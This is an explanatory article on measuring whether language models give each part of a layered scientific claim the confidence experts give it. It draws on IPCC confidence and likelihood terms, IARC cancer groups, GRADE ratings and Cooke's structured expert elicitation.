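# Measuring whether language models distinguish levels of scientific consensus within a layered claim

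## What does it mean to tell the settled parts of a claim from the contested ones?

A layered claim is a claim made of several parts on which expert agreement or evidence differs. In public argument about science, a sentence about a vaccine, a pesticide or the climate often combines something no specialist doubts with something specialists have argued over for decades. Many people now ask language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, whether such sentences are true. A good answer gives each part the confidence that experts give it. To check whether a model does this, a tester compares its confidence in each part with a record of expert judgement, both of which need defining first.

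Climate change supplies the working example. Here is a sentence of a kind anyone might meet in a newspaper, with its parts numbered:

> The planet is warming (1) because humans burn fossil fuels (2); it will be three degrees hotter by 2100 (3), the damage will wreck the world economy (4), and governments must stop building coal plants now (5).

It is settled that the planet is warming and that humans are the cause. The *Summary for Policymakers Headline Statements* from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, open with the words "It is unequivocal that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land." The amount of future warming is less certain because it depends on future emissions and on the climate's physical response, which scientists can estimate only within a range. On damage, a commentary from the London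 School of Economics (LSE) quotes the IPCC's 2022 conclusion that the published global estimates do not allow "identification of a robust range". The demand about coal plants is not a scientific finding.

So "true" and "false" are both bad answers to the whole sentence, and a single percentage is not much better. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert gives 99 per cent to warming, 99 per cent to the human cause if there is warming, 70 per cent to the predicted amount if both hold, and 40 per cent to the predicted damage if that amount arrives. Multiplying these gives 27 per cent for the whole sentence, which doesn't show how confident the expert is in any one part.

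Splitting a claim into parts takes some judgement. *Beyond True or False* (Kargupta, Tian and Han, 2025) defines an aspect of a claim as a component that can be evaluated independently. It splits "vaccine A is better than vaccine B" into efficacy, safety and distribution, then splits safety by age group. *CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) aims for pieces that each contain at most one checkable assertion, and its program tests for this by grammar, for example by flagging a piece that joins two clauses with separate subjects. This test can miss some layers, because a sentence like "Ruinous man-made warming has begun" has one clause and one subject but asserts a trend, a cause and a scale of damage.

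Which parts of a claim count as contested also depends on how the claim is divided. In the passage that LSE quotes, the IPCC has high confidence that global economic damage rises non-linearly with warming, and equally high confidence that nobody can yet give a robust range for its size. "Damage" is therefore too broad to treat as one part, because how it grows with warming is more settled than how large it will be. When one part depends on another, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, tell authors to evaluate and report the certainty of the conditional finding separately. For example, an expert may be quite sure what three degrees of warming would do to a reef but quite unsure whether that warming will happen.

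Expert documents also contain layered claims. In *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, Koneru, Joe and colleagues (2026) found key messages in the U.S. National Climate Assessment that carried several confidence labels. They split these messages into single claims, each with one label, and a specialist among them checked the result. This gives a clear standard of comparison, but it also removes the layering before any model sees the claims.

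### What "contested" can mean

Specialists leave questions open for different reasons. Sometimes researchers have run few or no studies. IPBES, the biodiversity counterpart of the IPCC, uses the term "inconclusive" when evidence is limited and there are major gaps in knowledge.

Experts can also disagree when there is plenty of evidence. IPBES calls a question "unresolved" when multiple independent studies exist but their conclusions do not agree. The total economic cost of climate change seems closer to this case, since economists have published many estimates using methods whose results are hard to compare. More studies would fix a shortage of evidence, but they might not resolve a disagreement about method.

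A wide range of estimates differs from disagreement, because experts can agree on the range. Suppose two oceanographers forecast how far the sea will rise at a port. If both say between 20 and 80 centimetres, they agree, and a model that reports "scientists disagree" is wrong. If one says 20 and the other says 80, they do disagree, even though the lowest and highest figures are the same as before. The amount of warming is mostly a case of an agreed range. The OECD treats the uncertainty in climate sensitivity (roughly, how much a given rise in greenhouse gases will warm the planet) as a range for the size of the response, while confidence in the basic physics is high.

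A claim can also depend on values. Whether governments must stop building coal plants depends partly on findings about coal, and partly on how much people alive now owe to people not yet born and on who should pay. Two experts with identical forecasts can therefore disagree. No scientific body's confidence rating settles the question, so a tester has no expert label (a level, category or probability from experts) to use as the standard. The tester can still check whether a model presents the recommendation as a finding.

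Published schemes for sorting claims handle thin evidence in incompatible ways. Kargupta and colleagues argue that a claim may lack support because nobody has done the research or because scientists have not reached consensus, and that neither makes it false. In their example, an 80:20 split between supporting and opposing papers suggests consensus, while a 60:40 split or sparse data signals disagreement or limited research, so the example does not separate those two cases. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) uses "uncertain" only when relevant evidence exists but fails to resolve the claim. It uses "refute" both for claims that the evidence contradicts and for claims with no substantial evidence behind them. The reasoning is that whoever makes a claim bears the burden of proof, and that the verdict is about whether accepting the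 claim is warranted, not whether the claim is false. That seems reasonable for a fact-checker deciding what to accept, but it would be a poor way to test whether a model knows the state of expert opinion, because a model that called every unstudied claim refuted could score full marks.

Public controversy is separate from all of these. The human cause of global warming is still politically disputed in many countries, although the IPCC calls it unequivocal, while some deep disagreements among experts are never reported in the news. Test designers can blur this distinction. In *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, a Google DeepMind paper, Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026) had an automated auditor look for overconfident answers on claims that are "controversial, scientifically debated, historiographical, or split-consensus". This puts all four in one category, even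 though a claim can easily be controversial without being any of the others.

### Calibrated to what?

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70 per cent of the days to which she gives a 70 per cent chance of rain. Researchers often test language models similarly, using questions with known answers. Self-calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence in its answers and how often those answers are right. It can't be measured on a question such as how much economic damage there will be in 2100, because nobody knows the answer.

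Calibration to experts is the agreement between the confidence a model gives a statement and the confidence experts give it. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2023), in *CLIMATEX*, made this testable by collecting 8,094 sentences from IPCC reports, each labeled with the confidence level its authors assigned, and asking models to supply the level for a sample of them. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) gave the same task to newer models that reason at length before they answer. The task measures fidelity to the state of knowledge, so a model that matches mistaken experts scores well even though it is mistaken too.

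A model's rating of a statement is easy to confuse with its confidence in that rating. Suppose experts have low confidence in a statement about future rainfall, and a model asked for their rating answers "low" with 90 per cent confidence. The 90 per cent is the model's confidence in its guess about the experts, which is a matter of self-calibration. A tester who mistook it for the rating would record near-certainty about a statement the model had rated "low".

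Another distinction lies between putting statements in the right order and giving each the right level. Take three parts of one claim and two imaginary models, with confidence in per cent:

| | Part A | Part B | Part C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 95 | 60 | 30 | 62 |
| Model 1 | 99 | 90 | 80 | 90 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 62 | 63 | 62 |

Model 1 ranks the parts in the right order but rates every one too high. Model 2 has no bias, because its average rating equals the experts' average. Bias is the average amount by which a model's ratings lie above or below the expert labels. But Model 2 rates all the parts nearly the same, and the small differences are in the wrong direction. It lacks separation, which is a difference in confidence, in the right direction, between parts that experts rate differently. Model 1 has some separation, with 19 points between its highest and lowest ratings,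 compared with 65 for the experts.

GPT-4 behaved somewhat like Model 2 when Lacombe and colleagues tested it in June 2023, without worked examples in the prompt. Its average rating was only 0.04 of a level above the experts', so someone looking only at the average would have thought the model nearly perfect. But for each full level the experts' rating rose, GPT-4's rose by only about 0.22 of a level.

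### Two opposite errors

A model can fail to separate the parts of a layered claim in two ways. It can spread certainty by stating the contested parts with a confidence warranted only for the settled part. It can also spread doubt by treating the settled part as less certain because other parts are still open. The extreme form of spreading doubt is false balance, which means presenting a settled matter as if experts were evenly divided.

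Neither error requires a false sentence. Consider this reply to the newspaper claim above:

> Scientists are certain that human emissions are warming the planet. Three degrees of warming would bring higher seas and more extreme heat. Some studies put the economic loss at a tenth of world output or more. Every year of delay makes the problem harder to solve.

An expert could defend each line. But the reply leaves out the studies with much lower figures and the IPCC's refusal to name a range, and nothing after the first sentence tells the reader that the certainty has run out. Now the opposite:

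> The climate is a complex system that has always varied. Researchers still debate how fast it will change and what that will cost. Most of them attribute recent warming largely to human activity. Estimates of the damage differ widely.

This is also defensible, since "most of them" is true in the same way as "most doctors think smoking is harmful." But because the phrase follows a line about debate, it makes the human cause sound like the majority side of an open argument.

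A sentence-by-sentence fact check would pass both replies, because their faults are in what they omit, how they order their claims and how much a hedge covers. A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens an assertion, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) reviews language research in which annotators mark an uncertainty word together with the text it governs. In "it may be that emissions are warming the planet and that growth will suffer", the "may" covers both claims, though only the second warrants it. Marking scope would catch that error, but probably not the one in the second reply above, where the doubt carries over from one sentence to the next.

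Counting hedges doesn't work either. Madras and colleagues mark a response as unhedged only when it contains no hedging words, which is workable for a single disputed question such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. But under this rule, a response to a layered claim would count as hedged if it contained one "may", even if it hedged the human cause and stated the economic ruin as fact. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* points out that confident wording isn't proof of error either, and it is the right wording for the settled part of a claim.

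### Four ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest method is to show the model a statement and a short list of levels, such as low, medium, high and very high, and record which one it chooses. Asking for a number instead allows finer differences. For example, *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) asks for a best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it is correct.

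A third method uses the probabilities behind a model's answer instead of the written answer. Before producing each token (a word or word fragment), a language model computes a probability for every possible next token. Koneru and colleagues list the confidence levels as options A to D, read off the probability the model gives to each letter, and rescale the four probabilities to add up to one. A result of 50 per cent "high", 40 per cent "very high" and 10 per cent "medium" gives more information than the single answer "high". The method needs access to the model's raw outputs, which the companies behind leading commercial models often withhold.

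Different ways of measuring confidence can give very different results for the same model. On a hard multiple-choice exam, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found average stated confidence 25 to 60 percentage points above the confidence implied by token probabilities. Token probabilities also depend on the prompt. Kim and Kang kept the answers the same and changed only the text before them, and the average token score rose from 0.15 after a bare question to 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) found that token probabilities were the best calibrated on multiple-choice questions and stated numbers the worst, with repeated sampling (asking many times and counting how often the answer recurs) and hedging words in between. These results concern self-calibration,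 and the ranking may not hold for agreement with experts.

The last method is to read the wording of free text, which is what users see. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that a model can have perfectly calibrated probabilities and still mislead in prose, because calibration scores assess a distribution that the reader never sees. Turning words into levels is difficult. Terranova and colleagues asked up to ten people in each of seven languages to give the lowest and highest confidence that a hedged answer conveyed. For English, the gap averaged about 23 percentage points, so a tester who converts "probably" into 0.7 claims more precision than readers have. Japanese speakers heard less confidence in the strongest expressions than speakers of the other languages did.

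## How do IPCC authors state how sure they are?

Readers disagree about what "probably" means, so the IPCC gives its authors a fixed vocabulary. Since 2010 this vocabulary has come from the guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, which defines about twenty terms for evidence, agreement, confidence and likelihood. Each chapter's author team attaches these terms to its main findings. Lacombe and colleagues collected the resulting expert labels to test language models.

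### From evidence to confidence

A team first rates the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency. This evidence may include theory, observations, model results and expert judgement. The rating is highest when several independent lines of good evidence agree.

The team then rates agreement across the scientific community as low, medium or high. This agreement can differ from consistency in the evidence, since ten weak studies may all find the same thing and still leave most specialists unpersuaded.

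Together, the two ratings indicate whether a question is open because of a shortage of research ("limited evidence, high agreement") or a dispute ("robust evidence, low agreement").

Next, the team combines the two ratings into a level of confidence: very low, low, medium, high or very high. Mastrandrea and colleagues give no formula for this. Confidence should tend to rise with evidence and agreement, but two teams may give different levels to the same pair of ratings. If evidence is robust and agreement is high, the team gives a confidence level or a probability. If only one of these holds, the team gives a confidence level or a probability when it can, and otherwise reports the two ratings. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, it reports only the two ratings.

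A single confidence level is easier to read, but it doesn't show the reasons for the rating. "Medium confidence" may rest on a few studies that everyone accepts or on many studies that scientists disagree about. A model that answered "scientists disagree" would be right only in the second case.

Low confidence means that the evidence doesn't support a firm view, not that the finding is probably false. Mastrandrea and colleagues write that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". For example, if nobody has kept good records of hail in a region, a team could have low confidence that hail has become more frequent there and equally low confidence that it hasn't. The two probabilities couldn't both be low, because a 20 per cent chance that hail has increased leaves an 80 per cent chance that it hasn't. So a model that calls a low-confidence finding "probably wrong" is misreporting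 the experts' judgement.

A collection of IPCC confidence labels will have gaps at both ends of the scale. Authors are supposed to use "low" and "very low" confidence only for areas of major concern, and to explain why they present such findings at all. When the evidence is overwhelming, they may state a finding as fact, without a label.

In 1996 the IPCC wrote only that the balance of evidence suggested a discernible human influence on climate. In 2007 it said greenhouse gases from human activity had "very likely" caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century. By 2021 it called the human influence "unequivocal", without a confidence or likelihood label. A test built only from labelled sentences therefore leaves out some of the most settled claims in the reports.

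### Adding a likelihood

The last step applies only when a team can put a probability on an outcome, for example from statistics, model runs or a formal survey of experts. It can then use one of these terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Standard |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | Additional |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Standard |
| Likely | 66–100% | Standard |
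| More likely than not | more than 50–100% | Additional |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Standard |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Standard |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Standard |
| Extremely unlikely | 0–5% | Additional |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Standard |

The 2007 report used the additional terms in a few places, and later authors may use them where appropriate. The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 97 per cent is likely, very likely and extremely likely. "Likely" therefore means a probability of about 66 per cent or more. Mastrandrea and colleagues describe the boundaries as fuzzy and prefer an exact range, such as 90 to 95 per cent, when the team has enough information to give one.

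IPCC authors use likelihood terms to state how probable an outcome is, and confidence levels to state how good their grounds are for that judgement. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can say with very high confidence that the next toss is about as likely as not to come up heads. Similarly, when IPCC authors call a finding "likely" with high confidence, they put the chance at roughly two in three or better and have good grounds for doing so. For example, a survey in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022) showed authors the IPCC finding that a collapse of a major system of Atlantic currents this century is very unlikely, with high confidence.

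"About as likely as not" states a probability, but it is easy to misuse because it sounds like "we don't know". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to use it to express a lack of knowledge, and to use the evidence and agreement ratings for that instead.

Authors should normally give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high, and they can then omit the confidence level. "Likely" on its own therefore implies high confidence. A tester who ranked all the labels on one scale, with "likely" below "high confidence", would be confusing probability with confidence.

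The parts of the newspaper claim from the previous section would therefore be labeled differently. The human cause has no label, authors can often give a range and a likelihood for a quantity like the amount of warming, and they should give a confidence level for economic damage if possible. To compare the parts, a tester needs a common scale, which the IPCC does not supply.

### Findings that depend on other findings

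In the guidance, Mastrandrea and colleagues treat layered claims as findings that are conditional on other findings. They ask for separate ratings of cause and effect, and they single out effects that would be serious and nearly certain if the cause occurred, even when the cause is doubtful. When a rating depends heavily on an assumption, authors should also rate their confidence in that assumption.

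The guidance has no rule for rating a layered claim as a whole. One can multiply probabilities along a chain, as in the earlier example that came to 27 per cent, but not confidence levels such as "high" and "medium". IPCC reports can therefore label many parts of a layered claim without labelling the claim itself.

IPCC authors sometimes merge claims that the guidance would keep separate. *Confident, likely, or both* (Janzwood, 2020) examined the IPCC's 2018 and 2019 special reports on 1.5 degrees of warming, land, and the ocean and ice. In many chapters, IPCC authors gave two related claims separate labels in the body text, then combined them in the executive summary into one broader claim with one label.

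Interviewees said that merging ratings was common practice. One said that their team took care to keep the merged rating traceable to the evidence. But someone who reads only the summary sees one label for what may be two parts with different levels of support. A tester who wants a separate label for each part has to look in the chapters.

### Before and after 2010

The IPCC's three working groups rated findings differently in the 2007 report, according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*. Working Group I, which covers the physical science, mostly used likelihood. Working Group II, which covers impacts and adaptation, combined confidence with likelihood. Working Group III, which covers ways of limiting climate change, rated evidence and agreement. A claim that ran from warming to damage to policy would have had labels from all of these scales.

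"Confidence" also had a different meaning then. High confidence stood for about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct, so on that scale low confidence did mean "probably wrong". In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures and recommended that authors stop using confidence to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes. The new guidance dropped the numbers. The next report on the physical science cautioned, in a passage that GreenFacts reproduces, that its ratings were difficult to compare directly with the earlier ones, partly because of this revision. A tester should therefore avoid pooling labels from before and after the change.

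The IPCC appears to have kept the 2010 guidance for its Seventh Assessment Report, which is now in preparation. It also kept the guidance for the sixth, so that ratings would stay consistent between reports. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), which a steering committee wrote for workshops that February, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements, although the IPCC did not review or endorse the paper. The IPCC scheduled expert review of Working Group I's first draft for August to October 2026, so any new scale would now reach authors late in their work.

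### How authors use the scales

Most people who read a report read its summary for policymakers, which governments approve line by line. Janzwood counted the uncertainty terms in the chapters and summaries of the special reports. In the chapters, authors often gave evidence and agreement ratings, and low-certainty findings were fairly common, but both were almost absent from the summaries. Evidence and agreement ratings made up none of the uncertainty terms in the summary on 1.5 degrees of warming, 1.5 per cent in the one on land and 0.5 per cent in the one on the ocean and ice.

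Authors told Janzwood that they wanted to use the summary's limited space for their most robust findings. One imagined governments responding to a list of low-confidence statements with "Tell us the things you know, not the things you don't know."

IPCC summaries give a larger share of their statements a "high" confidence label than the chapters do. This is sensible for briefing ministers, but it makes the summaries a poor sample of expert opinion. Labels taken only from the summaries would make climate science look more settled than it does in the chapters. A model that always answered "high" would also score better on the summaries than on the chapters, without knowing any more about the science.

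Authors also kept old habits despite the common guidance. In the report on 1.5 degrees of warming, a single chapter contained 71 per cent of the likelihood terms used across all chapters, and its team included 42 per cent of all the report's authors with Working Group I experience.

Janzwood also interviewed 14 people, including chapter authors and officials who train them, and found that they understood the scales in different ways. Most treated a likelihood as the output of a particular model or analysis, and confidence as a further judgement about whether to trust that output. One treated the two as interchangeable, so that "very likely" and "very high confidence" express about the same degree of trust. Most also converted evidence and agreement into confidence more or less mechanically. Two thought a confidence level adds something to these, because the authors are personally vouching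 for the finding.

Some of the practices they described were less principled. Some teams added the labels after writing the text, once they knew which findings would go into the executive summary. One author's chapter leader had strongly encouraged the team to end each section with a labelled sentence. Authors also found it hard to keep "likely" in its everyday sense out of their drafts, and at least one such use appeared in the land report. A program that collects labels by searching for the word would wrongly record that use as a probability of at least 66 per cent.

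Interviewees mostly blamed a lack of time, since special reports have short schedules and authors write them alongside their normal jobs. Only two of the 14 had worked on a Working Group I report, so the interviews provide little evidence about the group that uses likelihood most.

In 2018, Kause and colleagues reached more authors by emailing an online survey to scientists who were contributing to the IPCC's sixth round of reports. The survey link drew 346 clicks, but many people skipped questions, and between 210 and 247 answered each question about confidence levels. Among physical scientists, 87 per cent said they were familiar or very familiar with the guidance, compared with 64 per cent of social scientists and of engineers. Similarly, 81 per cent of physical scientists said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of the social scientists and engineers.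 But only 16 physical scientists answered, so a single person changes their figures by about six percentage points.

One task presented pairs of evidence and agreement ratings and asked for a confidence level, with the option of declining to give one. The table sets the guidance beside the share who declined:

| Evidence | Agreement | What authors should give | Declined to give a confidence level |
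|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | High | Confidence or probability | 3% |
| Robust | Medium | Confidence or probability if possible | 6% |
| Medium | High | Confidence or probability if possible | 6% |
| Medium | Medium | No specific instruction | 4% |
| Robust | Low | Confidence or probability if possible | 14% |
| Limited | High | Confidence or probability if possible | 12% |
| Limited | Low | The two ratings only | 12% |

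As intended, the experts' confidence levels rose with the ratings for both evidence and agreement, and slightly more with evidence. But in the last row, 88 per cent gave a confidence level where the guidance calls for only the two ratings. Some "low confidence" labels in the reports may therefore belong to findings that should have no confidence level.

Another task tested the likelihood terms. Each expert gave a numerical range for "likely" and for "very unlikely", combined with either high or medium confidence, both in isolation and within IPCC sentences. Kause and colleagues counted an answer as accurate if it fell within the official range:

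| Term shown | With high confidence | With medium confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | 50% accurate | 18% accurate |
| Very unlikely | 42% accurate | 20% accurate |

The scoring was strict enough that an answer of 60 to 90 per cent for "likely" would have counted as wrong, even though the official boundaries are fuzzy. But accuracy fell by more than half when only the confidence level changed. With medium confidence, the experts gave wider ranges and moved both bounds towards 50 per cent. They seem to have treated weaker grounds for a probability as a reason to move it closer to 50 per cent, which mixes the likelihood and confidence scales that the guidance separates.

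The experts' ranges also differed in width from the official ones. For "very unlikely", their average range spanned about 16 percentage points rather than 10. A tester who converts the term into "0 to 10 per cent" is therefore using the official definition, which many IPCC authors would not have given.

### Are the labels good enough to be a standard?

If teams use the same words differently, a model may disagree with a label because of one team's habits rather than because the model is wrong about the science. Future Earth's *Medium confusion*, a commentary on the IPCC's 2014 report on impacts, goes further, arguing that a bare "high confidence" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and that estimates can stay too close to those in earlier reports.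 They suggest that members write down their own assessments before discussion starts.

IPCC authors have to show their reasoning. For every key finding, the chapter must contain what Mastrandrea and colleagues call a traceable account, which describes the evidence and agreement behind the rating. It may also explain how the team reconciled conflicting evidence and what it assumed. The InterAcademy Council had asked for such accounts in its 2010 review. A tester who doubts a rating can look up the reasons for it, and can often find out whether "medium confidence" reflects a shortage of studies or a dispute.

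This reply answers only part of the objection, because another team could still reach a different judgement from the documented one. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (Miersch and colleagues, 2026) argues that the framework often leads to confidence statements based on expert judgement rather than on a transparent process that others could repeat. For evidence on how climate policies have worked, the paper proposes basing the ratings on systematic reviews, which search for and appraise studies by a set procedure.

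The most direct check would be to have separate teams rate the same literature and compare their labels. Neither Janzwood nor Kause and colleagues did this, so their results show that authors apply the scales differently, but not how much two teams' labels would differ.

The IPCC workshop paper argues that AI cannot assign confidence ratings, partly because the ratings draw on expert knowledge that may not yet be published. A test of calibration to experts is less demanding, since the model only has to match the rating that experts gave. But a model that weighed the published studies well could still miss a rating because it lacked that unpublished knowledge.

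The objection weakens fine comparisons more than coarse ones. The inconsistencies found by Janzwood and by Kause and colleagues mostly concern which scale authors choose, how they combine ratings and what they leave out of summaries. They don't suggest that one team would assign "very high confidence" where another would assign "low". If a model rates a "high" finding as "medium", it may be no further from the label than a second team of experts would have been. But if it gives the same rating to an unequivocal finding and a low-confidence one, inconsistency among IPCC authors is unlikely to explain the error.

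Layered claims are more prone to the problem than single statements, because their parts often come from different working groups. If a physical scientist rated the warming and an economist rated the damage, some of the difference between the labels may come from the habits of their fields. The traceable accounts are the best available check on this, but reading them takes far longer than collecting the labels.

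## What other records of expert judgement can serve as a standard?

The IPCC's confidence levels cover only climate science, and each one is a rating that a team of authors agreed on together. For claims about food, medicine or economics, a tester has to find expert labels elsewhere. There are four main kinds of record:

| Record | What the experts do | What the label measures |
|---|---|---|
| Panel rating | Review the evidence together and agree on a category | How strong a committee thinks the evidence is |
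| Elicited probabilities | Each give probabilities or ranges privately | How likely each expert thinks an outcome is |
| Poll | Each vote on a statement | How many specialists accept it |
| Literature count | Publish papers, which someone else sorts by position | How many papers support each position |

Expert polls, panel ratings and literature counts can produce different results for the same statement. Suppose every toxicologist suspects that a certain mould causes cancer, but only three small studies exist. A poll would show complete agreement, a panel would rate the evidence as weak, and a literature count would total three papers.

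### Panel ratings

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes panels of scientists to judge whether chemicals, viruses, occupations and other exposures can cause cancer. Its rules, in IARC's *Preamble* (2019), tell each panel to weigh studies of people, experiments on animals, and research into biological mechanisms. The panel then assigns the exposure to a group. IARC gave these totals in its online database in July 2026:

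| Group | Meaning | Usual basis | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carcinogenic to humans | Studies of people establish the cause | 135 |
| 2A | Probably carcinogenic | Two lines of evidence, such as limited evidence in people and sufficient evidence in animals | 98 |
| 2B | Possibly carcinogenic | One such line | 329 |
| 3 | Not classifiable | Most other cases | 498 |

IARC groups things by the strength of the evidence that they can cause cancer (the hazard), not by how much cancer they cause at a given exposure (the risk). Tobacco smoking and processed meat are both in Group 1, though smoking is far more dangerous. IARC's label therefore applies only to the first part of a claim such as "processed meat causes cancer, and a daily bacon sandwich is as bad as smoking".

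Group 3 is the hardest to use as a standard. A panel can find the evidence in people inadequate because there are no studies, because the studies are poor, or because good studies conflict. Since 2019, Group 3 has also included substances that seem harmless. IARC previously had a Group 4 for these, "probably not carcinogenic to humans", but Perfetti and Smith (2019), in *An approximated one-quarter of IARC Group 3 (unclassifiable) chemicals*, counted only one member, the nylon ingredient caprolactam. They argue that about a quarter of the chemicals in Group 3 belonged in Group 4.

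Samet, Chiu and colleagues (2019) explain in *The IARC Monographs* that IARC merged the two groups partly because it reviews only agents that some evidence already links to cancer. They add that ruling out any hazard would require good data on every susceptible population, type of exposure and type of cancer, which is nearly impossible to get. Panels can still add a sentence saying that a substance is probably not carcinogenic, but a tester who collects only the group numbers will miss it.

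*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* tested language models on IARC's groups, which it described as five levels of confidence, including the discontinued Group 4. The order from Group 1 to Group 4 makes sense as a ranking of how likely a substance is to cause cancer, but less sense as a ranking of how sure the experts are, because a panel that chose Group 4 was surer of its answer than one that chose Group 3. The groups' uneven sizes are another problem, because a model that always answered "Group 3" would be right 47 per cent of the time.

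Labels also go out of date. The occupational health association AIHA (2025) reported that IARC has moved talc to Group 2A, replacing earlier ratings. Ratings made under older rules stay in force until IARC reviews the substance again, so a tester should record the year of each label.

Medical panels often use a different scale, GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome of a treatment as high, moderate, low or very low. "High" means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the true effect is probably substantially different. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, while that from observational studies usually starts at low. Panels then lower the rating for flawed studies, conflicting results, imprecise estimates, evidence that addresses the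 question only indirectly, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. They can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

GRADE suits layered claims because each outcome gets its own rating. For "this drug prevents heart attacks and helps people live longer", a panel might rate the evidence high for heart attacks and low for survival. Panels also grade their recommendations separately from the evidence, which helps a tester separate findings from advice. But as with the IPCC's levels, only the panel's notes show whether a "low" rating reflects too little evidence or conflicting results.

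### Individual probabilities

*Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement* points out that committees try to remove uncertainty by making their members agree. Expert elicitation instead uses a structured procedure to collect each expert's judgements, often as probabilities. Roger Cooke set out one widely used version, the Classical Model (or Cooke's method), in 1991. It gives more weight to experts who prove good at judging their own uncertainty.

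Analysts ask each expert target questions and seed questions. Nobody yet knows the answers to the target questions, such as how much run-off from Greenland will raise the sea by 2100. The seed questions come from the same field, but the analysts know the answers and the experts don't. A seed question might be how much ice Iceland's glaciers gained or lost in a particular past year.

For every question, an expert gives a low value, a median and a high value. The expert should think there is a 5 per cent chance that the truth is below the low value and a 5 per cent chance that it is above the high one. With 20 seed questions, about one true answer should therefore fall below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. Here are three invented experts:

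| | Below low value | Low to median | Median to high | Above high value | Accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | | | |
| Ana | 1 | 8 | 10 | 1 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 70% |
| Chloe | 2 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0.27 | 1.6 | 30% |
| Ben | 6 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0.000001 | 3.0 | 0% |

The accuracy score, which Cooke's followers also call calibration, is roughly the probability that an expert with sound ranges would do at least this badly by chance. The calculation compares the share of true answers in each column (*s*) with the expected share (*p*). It adds up *s* × ln(*s*/*p*) across the four columns and multiplies the sum by twice the number of questions. Chloe's total is 3.96, and a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives a 27 per cent chance of a total at least that high. Ben's total is 30, and the chance of a total at least that high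 is about one in a million.

Informativeness is higher when an expert's ranges are narrower. The analysts multiply each expert's accuracy and informativeness scores, exclude anyone whose accuracy is below a cut-off such as 0.01, and rescale the remaining products into weights that add up to 100 per cent. Ben gave the narrowest ranges, but 12 of the 20 true answers fell outside them, so he gets no weight.

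Suppose Ana's range for a target question implies a 10 per cent chance that the sea will rise by more than a metre at some port, Chloe's implies 30 per cent and Ben's implies 90 per cent. With weights of 0.7 for Ana, 0.3 for Chloe and 0 for Ben, the weighted answer is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 30 = 16 per cent. A simple average would be 43 per cent.

Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019), in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, applied the method to Greenland and Antarctica. In early 2018, 22 specialists attended workshops in Washington and near London, where they discussed the target questions together but answered them privately. There were 16 seed questions. The weighted answers gave this spread for how much the ice sheets will have raised the sea by 2100, in centimetres:

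| Warming by 2100 | 5th percentile | 17th | Median | 83rd | 95th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 3 | 12 | 26 | 53 | 81 |
| 5 °C | 7 | 22 | 51 | 112 | 178 |

A tester can turn the experts' estimates into many statements with numerical labels. "If the planet warms by two degrees, ice sheets will add more than 26 centimetres" has a probability of 50 per cent, and the same statement with 81 centimetres has a probability of 5 per cent. Bamber and colleagues specified the warming so that the answers would not include the experts' uncertainty about how sensitive the climate is to emissions. The labels therefore apply to one part of a layered claim, how the ice responds to warming.

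Combining estimates for the parts into a total also requires a judgement about how the parts depend on each other. For the hotter scenario in 2300, the 95th percentiles for Greenland, West Antarctica and East Antarctica add up to 1,208 centimetres, but all three are unlikely to reach such extremes together. Using the experts' judgements about this dependence, the analysts calculated a 95th percentile of 966 centimetres for the total. If they had treated the ice sheets as independent, it would have been 823 centimetres.

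It is less clear whose opinion the published spread represents, because only eight of the 22 experts received any weight. A cut-off chosen to maximise the combined score would have left only two experts. Giving every expert equal weight produced ranges roughly twice as wide as those from the two-expert version.

Equal weights are probably a better standard for a language model than Cooke's weights. Cooke's weights are meant to give the best estimate of sea level, but calibration to experts concerns what specialists in general believe, and equal weights come closer to that. Equal weights also avoid the uncertainty involved in choosing weights, as *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) notes.

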